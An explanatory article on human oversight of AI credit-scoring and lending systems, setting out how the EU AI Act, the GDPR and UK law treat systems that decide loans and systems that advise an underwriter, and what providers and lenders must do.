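# Human oversight of AI that decides or advises on loans

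## How AI is used in lending and which rules apply

Human oversight of AI in lending means people checking, correcting and, when necessary, overruling systems that assess loan applications. Banks have scored applicants by statistical formula for decades. Machine-learning models now do some of that scoring and can pick up combinations of factors that the older formulas miss. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have begun to read and write the accompanying documents. Some lenders let a system approve or refuse an application without human review. Others pass its output to an underwriter, the employee who assesses an application and decides it or recommends a decision. Useful human oversight differs a good deal between the two arrangements.

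Nearly all European banks use AI, but much of it has nothing to do with deciding loans. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes common standards for banks, reported in *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) that 92% of EU banks were deploying AI and the other 8% were testing or discussing it. Far fewer banks use AI for credit scoring. In 2025 the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, held workshops with 13 banks that used AI for credit scoring or fraud detection, and published their unaudited answers in *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025). Ten of the 13 used AI for credit scoring, and the ECB said these ten were about 67% of the large banks that reported such a use in production. That implies a total of about 15 banks, compared with the 110 large banks that supplied data for 2024, according to Singh,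 Schupbach and colleagues (2025) in *AI's impact on banking*, the supervisors' own article on the workshops.

### From application form to decision

When someone applies online for €12,000 to buy a car, the form asks about income, employment, housing costs and existing debts. The lender then collects evidence to compare with the answers: a report from a credit bureau (a company that keeps records of people's borrowing and repayment), payslips, and often recent transactions from the applicant's bank account. AI can already be used at this stage, to read the salary off a scanned payslip or sort a year of transactions into rent, groceries and gambling. If the software reads a monthly salary of €2,900 as €2,090, every later step uses the wrong figure, even though few people would call this work decision-making.

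Next, the computer checks every applicant against the same fixed policy rules, which staff write in advance and which require no AI. The applicant must be an adult, live in the country, have no recent insolvency and owe no more than a set share of income. Failing one of these rules usually ends the application, whatever the score would have been.

An application that passes gets a score, which ranks it by the estimated probability that the applicant will fail to repay. The older method, logistic regression, gives each factor a weight, adds up the weighted factors and converts the total into a probability. Singh and colleagues report that the banks in the ECB workshops mainly used models built from decision trees. Such a model puts each application through many branching sequences of tests, such as whether income or account age is above a set figure, and combines the results. It tends to predict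 better than logistic regression, but it has no simple list of weights, so banks need extra tools to work out which factors drove a given score. Many of the banks kept their older tools running alongside the new ones, at least for a while. None of the banks let a model keep learning after deployment, so a model changes only when the bank changes it.

The lender then compares the score with a cut-off, the lowest score its rules approve. Managers choose the cut-off and may lower it when the bank wants to grow or raise it when they expect a recession, so the score alone does not determine whether an applicant is refused.

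Applications that are close to the cut-off or contain something odd may go to an underwriter instead, a step called referral. The underwriter sees the score and perhaps the main factors behind it, may ask the applicant for another document, and then approves the application, refuses it or changes the amount. A human decision that differs from the system's output, in either direction, is called an override. At the end, the applicant gets either an offer with a rate and terms or a refusal.

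Lenders use language models mostly to support the underwriter. The models can condense a long file into a page or draft the credit memo, the internal document that sets out the case for and against a loan. It is hard to tell how many lenders use them on loan files. The EBA lists summarising documents and drawing insights from them among banks' uses of general-purpose AI, but does not link this to credit specifically. In *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, a speech on behalf of the ECB's banking supervisors, Machado (2026) named document analysis and front-line work among the areas where banks increasingly deploy generative AI. None of the 13 banks in the ECB's workshops reported using it for credit scoring itself, and they cited development time, cost and trustworthiness as obstacles. The workshops took place between May and August 2025, so these findings may be out of date. A language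 model can also affect a loan without being used for scoring, because an underwriter who reads its summary instead of the file cannot weigh what the summary left out.

### Deciding, advising and the arrangement in between

A deciding system is an AI system that approves or refuses credit without a person judging the individual case. An advisory system gives a score, recommendation or summary to a person who then decides. The same scoring model can be either, depending on how the lender uses its output.

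The same AI system often decides some loan applications and advises on others. For example, a lender that scores applicants from 0 to 1,000 might automatically approve those above 620, automatically refuse those below 540, and refer the rest to underwriters. The system decides the outcome for an applicant who scores 700 or 450, but only advises on one who scores 580. If the lender describes this set-up as having a "human in the loop", the description is accurate only for the middle band. The width of that band depends partly on staffing, because widening it sends more files to underwriters, whose time is limited.

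Banks in the ECB workshops described something similar. They used AI to support human credit decisions, except for small retail loans, which banks automate "sometimes" according to one ECB slide and "often" according to another. Some banks gave more human attention to larger loans, riskier applicants and more complex products. The banks disagreed on what "human in the loop" meant. At some, it meant only that an employee would explain the decision to a customer who asked, which makes the AI a deciding system under the definitions above.

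Online lenders seem to automate more of the lending decision than banks do. In *FinTech and traditional banks*, Cometa describes banks as lenders where expert judgement matters and a decision takes days or weeks. Cometa describes fintech lenders as technology firms whose models decide in minutes and whose staff often see only the cases that the system escalates. These are general types, and many banks now also approve small loans in minutes.

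### Wrong refusals and wrong approvals

With or without AI, lenders sometimes refuse applicants who would have repaid (wrong refusals) and approve applicants who will not repay (wrong approvals). A stricter cut-off for approval reduces wrong approvals but increases wrong refusals, and a looser one does the opposite. A better model can reduce both errors, but no model can eliminate them, because a score only estimates how likely an applicant is to repay.

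A little arithmetic, with invented figures, shows how many wrong refusals a sensible lender will accept. Suppose the €12,000 car loan earns the lender €900 over its life if the borrower repays, and costs it €6,000, after whatever it recovers, if the borrower defaults. Write *p* for the probability of default. Lending is profitable on average when

(1 − *p*) × 900 > *p* × 6,000,

which means when *p* is below 900/6,900, or about 13%. Now take 100 applicants whose risk the model correctly puts at 20%. The lender refuses them all, and on its own accounts it should, since lending to them would bring in €72,000 and lose €120,000. Yet 80 of the 100 would have repaid.

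Those 80 refusals are wrong, but a reviewer who has only the model's information cannot tell them apart from the other 20. A person with the right information can, however, recognise and correct an assessment that is wrong because the software misread a payslip, the credit report includes a namesake's debt, or the form has no field for the permanent contract the applicant has just signed. Oversight meant to correct errors has to focus on cases like these, and it should not be blamed for missing the 80.

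A wrong approval costs the lender money and harms the borrower through arrears, a damaged credit record and, with a mortgage, possibly the loss of a home. A wrong refusal costs the lender the €900 it would have earned, and the applicant either borrows elsewhere at a higher rate or goes without the car and perhaps the job that required one. The inequality above leaves out the harm to borrowers and applicants, so a lender that sets its cut-off purely by profit gives that harm no weight.

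The lender also learns more about its wrong approvals than its wrong refusals. A wrongly approved borrower eventually misses payments, but the lender's records cannot show whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Models learn from those same records. Machado warned that historical data in retail credit may embed structural biases, and that bias can threaten the bank's own soundness if it leads the bank to underestimate or misprice risk.

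### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU's main law on AI is Regulation 2024/1689, the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts uses of AI by the harm they can do. It bans a few practices, requires disclosure for some others, such as chatbots, and leaves most uses unregulated. It places its strictest duties short of a ban, including human oversight, on the categories of use it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's official guide for general readers, *AI Act*, gives credit scoring that denies people a loan as an example of high-risk use. Some older scoring tools may fall outside the Act because they do not count as AI. Singh and colleagues noted in November 2025 that it was still unclear whether logistic regression did.

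An organisation's duties depend on whether it is the provider or the deployer of the AI system. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The deployer, here the lender, is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. If a bank buys a scoring model from a software firm, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

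A bank that builds a scoring model and runs it on its own applicants is both the provider and the deployer. It counts as a provider even if it never sells the model, because putting a system into use under its own name is enough. The law firm Hogan Lovells concludes in *AI regulation in financial services* that such a bank bears the full set of obligations for high-risk systems. This is probably common among large banks, since most of those in the ECB's small sample had developed their credit models in-house.

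Under Article 25 of the Act, a lender that deploys a vendor's high-risk system may also become its provider if it substantially modifies the system. A bank that customises heavily may therefore take on duties it expected the vendor to carry. Hogan Lovells considers this rule particularly relevant in finance, where lenders frequently fine-tune a supplier's model on their own data or adapt it to their own credit policies.

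### When the duties begin

Under the original Act, the high-risk duties would have applied from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It is dated 8 July 2026, was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

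The legislators' reasons were that technical standards and guidance were late and that member states had been slow to set up the national authorities. Standards matter because the Act presumes that a system which conforms to a harmonised European standard meets the corresponding requirements. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date. So a lender designing its human oversight now has no harmonised standard for it.

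Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of a high-risk system already in service before a cutoff date only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* gives both the old and the amended wording. The cutoff was 2 August 2026, but it is now the date on which the high-risk rules start to apply, which for credit assessment is 2 December 2027. A bank could therefore put a scoring model into service in November 2027 and stay exempt from the high-risk duties indefinitely if it leaves the design unchanged. "Operators" includes both providers and deployers, so the exemption covers the lender's duty to oversee the model as well as the provider's duty to build it properly. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030.

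According to the amendment's recitals, the explanatory part of the law, the exemption applies to a system's type and model rather than to each copy. If a vendor first sold a scoring product in 2026, a lender that buys the same product in 2029 may still use it under the exemption, provided the design has not changed.

Much then depends on what counts as a significant change. The European Commission's *Recital 177* page, which reproduces a recital of the original Act, equates it in substance with a substantial modification, which can also turn a deployer into a provider. Replacing logistic regression with decision trees would presumably qualify, while correcting a spelling mistake on the underwriter's screen would not. It is less clear whether retraining the same kind of model on newer data would qualify. Lenders make this change most often, because a model fitted to past applicants loses accuracy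 as the economy and the applicants change. The workshop banks do not let their models learn by themselves, so each retraining is a deliberate, dated change, and after December 2027 each will raise the question of whether it is significant. A cautious legal department might prefer to delay retraining, which would work against the law's aim of making these systems more reliable.

In the meantime, other laws bind lenders, and they cover older models too. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts significant decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing. Consumer credit law, chiefly the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 and, for home loans, the Mortgage Credit Directive of 2014, requires lenders to assess creditworthiness before they lend. Banks must also meet supervisory requirements on governance and risk control, which let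 supervisors ask whether a bank understands and controls its models. The ECB will not check compliance with the AI Act, a task that falls mainly to national financial supervisors. The EBA compared the Act with banking law in November 2025 and found no significant contradictions, but Hogan Lovells reports that it also found the Act makes no allowance for existing banking rules on human oversight. A bank that satisfies its prudential supervisor on human oversight will still have to show separately that it complies with the Act.

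## When a system that advises counts as one that decides

Adding an underwriter to a lending process can change how the GDPR applies to the lender, but it changes very little under the AI Act. Duties under the AI Act depend on what the software is for, while the GDPR's limits on automated decisions depend on whether a person really took part in the decision. A lender whose system only advises can therefore have all the AI Act's high-risk duties, and a lender that refuses people by a simple fixed rule, without AI, can still face the GDPR's limits.

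### Human involvement and the high-risk category

Point 5(b) of the AI Act's Annex III covers AI systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026) contains the most detailed official reading of that point. According to the draft, classification depends only on the system's intended purpose. An underwriter's presence does not change that purpose, so it cannot take the system out of the high-risk category. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and it would make little sense if providing that oversight exempted a system from the requirement.

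The Commission's lending example is advisory software that turns a person's payment behaviour and income into a number to support a decision on consumer credit or a mortgage. If a lender sends only applicants with mid-range scores to underwriters, its system is therefore high-risk for every applicant, including those an underwriter will judge. The same is true if the system produces a ranking or a label such as "medium risk" instead of a number.

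The provider defines the intended purpose through its instructions, sales material and technical documents. This matters for general-purpose language models, which vendors rarely sell as credit tools. If a vendor presents a model as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the European Commission would count those uses as part of the model's intended purpose. A vendor could not rely on a ban on credit assessment in its terms of service if its sales demonstration featured a loan file.

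Under Article 25, a lender can become a system's provider by substantially modifying it, or by changing its purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. A bank would probably become the provider of a credit assessment system if it used a general chatbot to assess whether applicants can repay, when the vendor had clearly excluded that use.

### The Article 6(3) exemptions

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that falls within a listed use but does not materially influence the decision. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

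- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning scanned documents into structured data, filing them in fixed folders or spotting duplicates.
- It improves work that a person has already finished, for instance by flagging a contradiction in a completed credit memo, without producing a materially different result.
- It compares finished human decisions with past patterns and reports deviations, which a person then reviews properly.
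- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by indexing, searching or linking files.

The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly. Providers assess their own systems, but they must document their reasoning before a system goes into use and register the system in an EU database. The authorities can reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to escape the rules.

Under the draft, a recommendation to an underwriter does not count as "preparatory", even though a person still has to make the decision. The test is how close the system's output comes to the final decision, and only general input qualifies as preparatory, such as a reference to the relevant law or to internal guidelines. Software that shows an underwriter the bank's policy on temporary contracts would qualify, but a report of "refuse, income unstable" evaluates the applicant, and the Commission considers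 any such specific recommendation or evaluation decisive.

The draft's examples from public benefits show how small the difference between an exempt system and a high-risk one can be. A chatbot that gives a case handler an applicant's age can be exempt, while one that answers legal questions about the applicant's eligibility is high-risk, even though the handler remains responsible for the decision. A tool that sorts documents by type can be exempt, but not if it labels them "useful" or "less useful". By the same logic, software that sorts bank transactions into rent and groceries is a borderline case, and software that marks some transactions as worrying is high-risk.

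Credit scores face a further obstacle because the exemptions never apply to systems that profile people. Profiling, a term the AI Act borrows from the GDPR, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation, reliability or behaviour. Predicting whether someone will repay clearly fits this definition, so any personal credit score probably counts as profiling, whatever the underwriter does with it afterwards.

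A provider also cannot avoid high-risk classification by splitting the work among several programs. Suppose a lender uses a set of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks and pass work to one another. One reads payslips, another sorts transactions, a third estimates what the applicant can afford and a fourth drafts a recommendation. The Commission would treat the four as a single high-risk system, even if the payslip reader alone would qualify for an exemption. A function keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and its output does not materially influence the individual case. A tool that only files payslips in the right folder should therefore be exempt, but one that passes income figures to the scoring model probably belongs to the high-risk system, because misreading €2,900 as €2,090 would influence the case.

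### Loans and tools outside the category

Point 5(b) covers only natural persons, so it excludes a system that assesses companies from their balance sheets. The European Commission is less clear about small firms. It treats sole traders as natural persons, but excludes a system that scores an unincorporated business from business data alone. It also excludes the assessment of an owner who backs a company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. But the preceding sentence in the Commission's text excludes company scoring only if the system is not meant to evaluate anyone's personal finances. A lender that checks a director's household budget before lending to the director's company could find support for arguing either that point 5(b) covers its system or that it doesn't.

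Fraud detection systems are also not high-risk, provided that detecting fraud is their main purpose. The usual example is a tool that looks for forged payslips or identity documents. The tool remains excluded even if its output feeds into the credit assessment, so a mistaken fraud flag could lead to a rejected application even though the high-risk oversight requirements don't apply to the tool. In contrast, the draft classes a tool that flags public benefits applications for possible fraud as high-risk, because the flag can delay or block the benefit. A false flag can also delay or block a loan, but the exception for credit is in the Act itself, and the Commission cannot remove it.

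A system that sets the interest rate is also out of scope, even if it uses a credit score, unless the same process also assesses the applicant. This leaves a gap, because a high enough rate can keep an applicant from borrowing just as a refusal would.

The draft also limits point 5(b) to essential services. Ordinary loans, mortgages, card limits and overdrafts count as essential, while premium credit cards and loans for leisure or travel do not. A system meant for both kinds of loan is high-risk, and the provider has to show that its product serves only the non-essential kind. Most personal-loan models presumably score people borrowing for a holiday as well as people borrowing for a new boiler, so the exclusion would not cover them.

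Banking tools that only value a home as collateral, watch existing loans for signs of trouble or calculate the capital a bank must hold are also not high-risk. A model that calculates capital and also scores applicants is high-risk. The exemption for older systems leaves open which changes to such a model bring it under the Act, but the draft gives banks some guidance. Banking law already defines which changes to capital models are material, and the Commission says that this definition "will be relevant", though not that it will be decisive.

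These guidelines still appear to be a draft in early December 2026. The consultation ran until 23 July, according to the European Commission's summary page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. In *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published*, the law firm Slaughter and May found no formal timetable for adoption, only a plan to finish before the high-risk rules apply. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance software vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. Uuk (2026) did not include adoption among the developments listed on 24 November in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The final text will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

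### Whether a traditional scorecard counts as AI

Software can be high-risk under the Act only if it is an AI system. Under the Act's definition, an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Many lenders still use scorecards, which are tables of points that analysts usually derive from logistic regression. Ten years at the same bank might add 30 points, and a recent missed payment might subtract 50. The Act's reach in the lending market depends on whether scorecards count as AI systems. The European Banking Federation's *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024) described credit scores as mostly the product of traditional techniques, including logistic regression and decision trees.

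Bertuzzi (2025), in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system*, reported that the Commission's departments disagreed over logistic regression in credit scoring, which delayed its guidelines on the definition of an AI system. The guidelines, published in February 2025, seemed to favour the lenders. They exclude systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up and approximate established methods "such as linear or logistic regression methods". A legal blog post, Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), quoted the exclusion and noted how much it could matter for underwriting. Read literally, the exclusion covers software that helps to run a regression, but it less clearly covers a credit score that a regression has produced.

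The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, argued in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that logistic regression meets the Act's definition. The final version of the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) followed in July, but four months later the ECB's supervisors still called the status of logistic regression unclear. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's association, lobbied for the narrower reading but concedes in *Artificial Intelligence* that the matter remains open to interpretation.

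*The EU AI Act and Its Implications for Credit Risk Models* (2025), by the consultancy Advisense, offers a workable way to tell which credit models count as AI. A scorecard is probably not AI if an analyst chose its variables by hand and its weights stay fixed, but a model that selects its own variables or regularly recalibrates its weights may be. On that view, the tree-based models that banks described to the ECB are well inside the definition, and a lender can reasonably treat an old scorecard as outside it, while keeping a written explanation in case a court disagrees.

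### What data protection law counts as an automated decision

The GDPR does not distinguish between AI and older software. Under Article 22, people have a right not to face decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing, which includes profiling, if those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

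Article 22 is worded as a right but works as a prohibition, so it protects applicants even if they don't object. A lender may use a system that counts as deciding only if the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the applicant, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the applicant has explicitly consented. A lender that relies on contract or consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

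The leading case on credit is *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, C-634/21, which the Court of Justice decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, calculates the probability that a person will meet their payment commitments and sells the result to lenders, who then decide whether to lend. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, it gave her only a general outline, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions and only helped its customers make theirs.

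The Court disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when it makes, carries out or ends a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores in almost all cases. The judges also worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's last step counted as the decision. The bureau would then owe the applicant no explanation under the rules on automated decisions, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the bureau had calculated the score.

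An advisory system can therefore take the legally relevant decision even though somebody else acts on it. The judgment does not define "strongly". A score that leads to refusal in almost all cases meets the standard, and one that an underwriter weighs as one of several serious considerations presumably does not. Much ordinary lending falls between these two cases.

### When human involvement is more than a formality

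Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a lender might try to avoid it by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal. In their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, known as WP251, Europe's data protection authorities said that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies the system's output without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight must be more than a "token gesture", which means that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

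A Dutch court applied this kind of test to Uber, which had closed the accounts of several drivers after its software linked them to fraud. Uber argued that a specialist team had examined each case. A lower court accepted this, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that the human part in the decisions had been little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what its reviewers did or what qualified them to do it, and nobody had spoken to the drivers. Losing a livelihood is different from being refused a loan, but the court's reasoning applies well to lending. A lender that relies on its underwriters to keep it outside Article 22 should expect to have to prove what they contributed.

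The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. This is awkward for lenders, because a credit score is a form of profiling and often largely determines the decision. The Act does not define "meaningful" further, although ministers can do so by regulation. Under the Act, lenders no longer need to meet one of the three exceptions to make a solely automated decision, unless it uses sensitive data such as health data. Lenders must still tell applicants about such decisions and let them respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention.

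The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, explains the idea in more detail in its guidance on AI and data protection, which predates the 2025 Act. It expects reviewers to check a recommendation actively, to weigh and interpret it, and to consider factors besides the system's inputs. The last expectation is demanding, because an underwriter who sees only the score and the variables behind it can do little except accept the score or guess.

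In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. The new text would also let a lender rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. That would make instant online lending easier to defend, but the word "solely" would remain, and so would the problem of token reviewers. This proposal is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI. Lenders must follow the current wording until the Parliament and the Council agree to change it.

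### Both tests on four arrangements

The table assumes an EU lender, an ordinary personal loan and software that counts as AI.

| Arrangement | High-risk under the AI Act? | Solely automated under the GDPR? |
|---|---|---|
| The system refuses the applicant instantly | Yes | Yes |
| A credit bureau's score settles the outcome | Yes, the bureau's system | Yes, starting with the bureau's score |
| An underwriter follows almost every recommendation | Yes | It depends on what the underwriter does |
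| An underwriter receives only an organised file | Probably not | No, if the underwriter really assesses it |

The AI Act and Article 22 both apply to an instant refusal based on the score. But one of the lender's fixed policy rules may reject the applicant first, for example because existing debts exceed a set share of income. That rule contains no AI, so the AI Act does not cover it. Article 22 still applies in full, because a machine has made a significant decision about the applicant.

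The draft guidelines expressly classify a credit bureau's scoring system as high-risk, even though other companies use the scores. Under the GDPR, it is harder for the bureau than for the lender to justify an automated decision. The bureau usually has no contract with the applicant, so it cannot easily claim that its decision was necessary for one, and it needs consent or a suitable national law instead. Whether it needs an exception at all depends on how its customers use the scores, which it may not know. A lender does not solve the problem by having a clerk sign the refusals, since a clerk who always follows the score adds no judgment of their own.

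An underwriter who follows almost every recommendation is a difficult case under the GDPR, but not under the AI Act. Under the AI Act, the system is high-risk because it gives a specific evaluation of the applicant, however often the underwriter follows it. Under the GDPR, a high rate of agreement is a warning sign, but it doesn't settle whether the system or the underwriter is deciding. If an underwriter agrees with 98 recommendations out of 100, the system may be good and the underwriter may have read each file and found two mistakes. Or the underwriter may have read nothing and changed two cases because the applicants telephoned.

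Workload helps to show whether a system advises or decides. An underwriter who handles 40 files in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each, while one who handles 300 has 96 seconds, which leaves little time to check documents such as payslips. It also matters whether the underwriter can see evidence that the model did not use, and whether the lender lets them approve someone the system wants to refuse. If underwriters may only turn approvals into refusals, every refusal by the system stands, and human review cannot help those applicants. People also tend to defer to a machine's advice even when they have the time and authority to reject it, so meeting these conditions does not prove that anyone exercised judgment.

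The organised file is the only arrangement that could fall outside both sets of rules. The draft guidelines give no lending example of it, but they exempt a tool that summarises medical reports for a benefits decision if the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. A tool that puts payslips in order, extracts the figures and links each one to its source looks similar, provided that no scoring model uses the output. If the summary starts to describe the applicant's income as "stable" or the spending as "risky", however, it is evaluating the person, and the tool becomes a high-risk system that profiles applicants. The lender also stops meeting the condition for the exemption if underwriters stop opening the documents because the summary is usually right, even if the software has not changed.

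## What the law requires of the system's supplier and of the lender

If a lending system counts as high-risk, the AI Act requires the provider to build it so that people can oversee it, and the lender to assign suitable people to oversee it. A bank that builds and runs its own model must do both. For credit assessment, these duties start on 2 December 2027.

### What the provider must build

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use, according to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination. A bank's loss on a wrong approval is not one of those risks, so a provider can't satisfy Article 14 merely by showing that reviewers help banks avoid bad loans.

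Providers also have to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines this as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. For example, a vendor's instructions might describe the score as one factor among several, but underwriters with a long queue may well treat it as decisive. The vendor probably has to design for that.

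The provider can build oversight measures into the software, such as a screen that links each income figure to the payslip it came from. The provider can also leave measures to the lender, such as having a second underwriter check refused mortgages, but it must identify them before it sells the system. The lender must then follow the provider's instructions, so the provider may decide much of what the lender's underwriters do. Providers have a commercial reason to require little oversight, because demanding instructions make a product more expensive to run.

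### The five abilities, applied to loans

Article 14(4) lists five abilities that the system must give the people who oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate".

The people who oversee the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. Suppose a vendor trained its model mostly on the records of salaried employees. An underwriter who knows this will give the score less weight when a freelance translator applies. If the system decides by itself, the person responsible monitors overall figures instead of individual applications, and should notice if the approval rate for freelancers falls from 60% to 45% in the week after an update. The vendor therefore has to disclose the weakness and supply the figures that would reveal the fall.

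Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output. This requirement is weaker than it may seem, because an underwriter who knows about automation bias can still follow a wrong recommendation. A vendor could argue that a warning in the manual meets it, although a warning that everyone ignores does little to make oversight effective.

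The people overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, using the tools available. A score of 580 out of 1,000 might mean an 87% chance of repayment on one lender's scale, not 58%, and an underwriter who doesn't know the scale is likely to misjudge applications. Lists of the main factors behind a score also need explaining. If the screen gives "eight months at current address" as the chief reason for a low score, the model has lowered the score because people with short tenancies defaulted more often in the past, even though this applicant may have moved for a better job.

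The fourth ability is to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. An underwriter might set the score aside for an applicant who has just arrived from abroad and has no local credit history, or reopen last week's refusal after finding that the credit report included the debt of someone else with the same name. The software has to make this possible in practice. If accepting a recommendation takes one click but rejecting it takes nine screens and a written justification, underwriters can still override the system, but the vendor would struggle to call the oversight effective.

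Finally, overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it in a "safe state", through a stop button or something similar. The vendor and the lender have to work out what a safe state means for loans, since the phrase suits a factory robot better than a scoring model. If an update made the payslip reader drop digits while 100 applications an hour were arriving, halting the system would do more harm than the fault if it then refused everyone by default. Holding new applications in a queue or sending them to underwriters would be safer. If someone noticed the fault after five hours, stopping the system would protect only later applicants, so the lender also needs the power to reverse decisions for the 500 who had already had an answer.

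### Where Article 14 separates deciding from advising

Article 14 has no separate rules for systems that decide and systems that advise, but it requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A system that refuses applicants by itself has more autonomy than one that advises an underwriter, so it needs stronger oversight if everything else is equal. In practice, the risks and context usually differ too. A bank might let software decide a €300 overdraft but have an underwriter decide a €300,000 mortgage with the software's advice. The overdraft system has more autonomy, but a mistake about the mortgage does far more damage. The Act does not specify how to weigh autonomy against potential damage.

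The clause on automation bias draws the distinction more directly. It applies to all high-risk systems, but "in particular" to those that provide information or recommendations for people to act on. The legislators evidently saw that adding an underwriter creates its own risk. A lender with an advisory system therefore has to oversee how its underwriters use the advice, as well as the advice itself.

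Article 14 of the AI Act probably does not require a person to look at every loan application. Its last paragraph sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for instance by their faces. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The legislators could have required human confirmation of each credit result too, but they did not. Under the Act, a system may refuse loans by itself, provided that people can monitor, correct and stop it. The GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions still apply.

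### The lender's duties under Article 26

The lender must follow the provider's instructions for using the system. It must also assign oversight to people who have the necessary "competence, training and authority" and the necessary support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. For an underwriter, competence presumably includes the ability to read a self-employed applicant's tax return, and training has to cover this particular system as well as lending in general. The Act doesn't define support, but it obviously includes enough time per file and someone to call when a score looks clearly wrong.

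Only the lender can give its underwriters the authority to overrule the system. If a vendor supplies a working override button but the lender forbids its underwriters to overturn refusals, the lender has arguably breached Article 26, even though the vendor may have complied with Article 14.

Article 26 lets lenders decide how to organise their own staff and resources when they carry out the oversight measures that the provider has indicated. If the provider's instructions said that "a qualified employee should review borderline cases", the lender would decide how many employees to hire and how long each review should take.

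To the extent that a lender controls the data going into the system, it must make sure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If a model is built to use transactions from an applicant's own account and the lender gives it those from a joint account, the partner's spending counts against the applicant. The lender is then at fault, even if the model works as designed.

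Lenders must monitor the system and keep the provider informed where relevant. If a lender has reason to think that the system may pose a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend the system. VDE's *Obligations for deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an overview by a German technology association, explains that this means a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A lender can hardly suspend its scoring model without another way to process applications, which a heavily automated lender may not have.

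The lender must also report any "serious incident" immediately, first to the provider and then to the authorities. The Act's definition includes any malfunction or incident that leads to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. A model that discriminates unlawfully against women would clearly qualify. It is less clear whether a single misread payslip would. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so a literal reading could make every such error reportable. It seems unlikely that the legislators wanted authorities to receive thousands of these reports, but the definition sets no minimum scale.

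The lender must keep the automatically generated system logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is short for lending because many borrowers who default do so later.

Lenders must also tell applicants when a high-risk system makes or assists with decisions about them, so adding an underwriter does not remove the duty. According to recital 93 of the Act, the notice should also state the system's intended purpose and the type of decisions it makes, and tell applicants about their separate right to an explanation.

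### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Before a lender first uses a high-risk credit system, it must assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights. Most private companies that use high-risk AI have this duty only if they provide public services, but Article 27 also applies it to those that use AI for credit assessment or for life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page explicitly mentions banks.

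The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists what the assessment must contain. For the car loans in the earlier examples, the lender would describe where it uses the score in its process, and how long and how often it expects to use the system. It would identify the groups the system is likely to affect, such as recent immigrants with short credit histories, and the specific harms they might suffer. It would also describe how it carries out human oversight and what it will do if the harms occur, including how it handles complaints.

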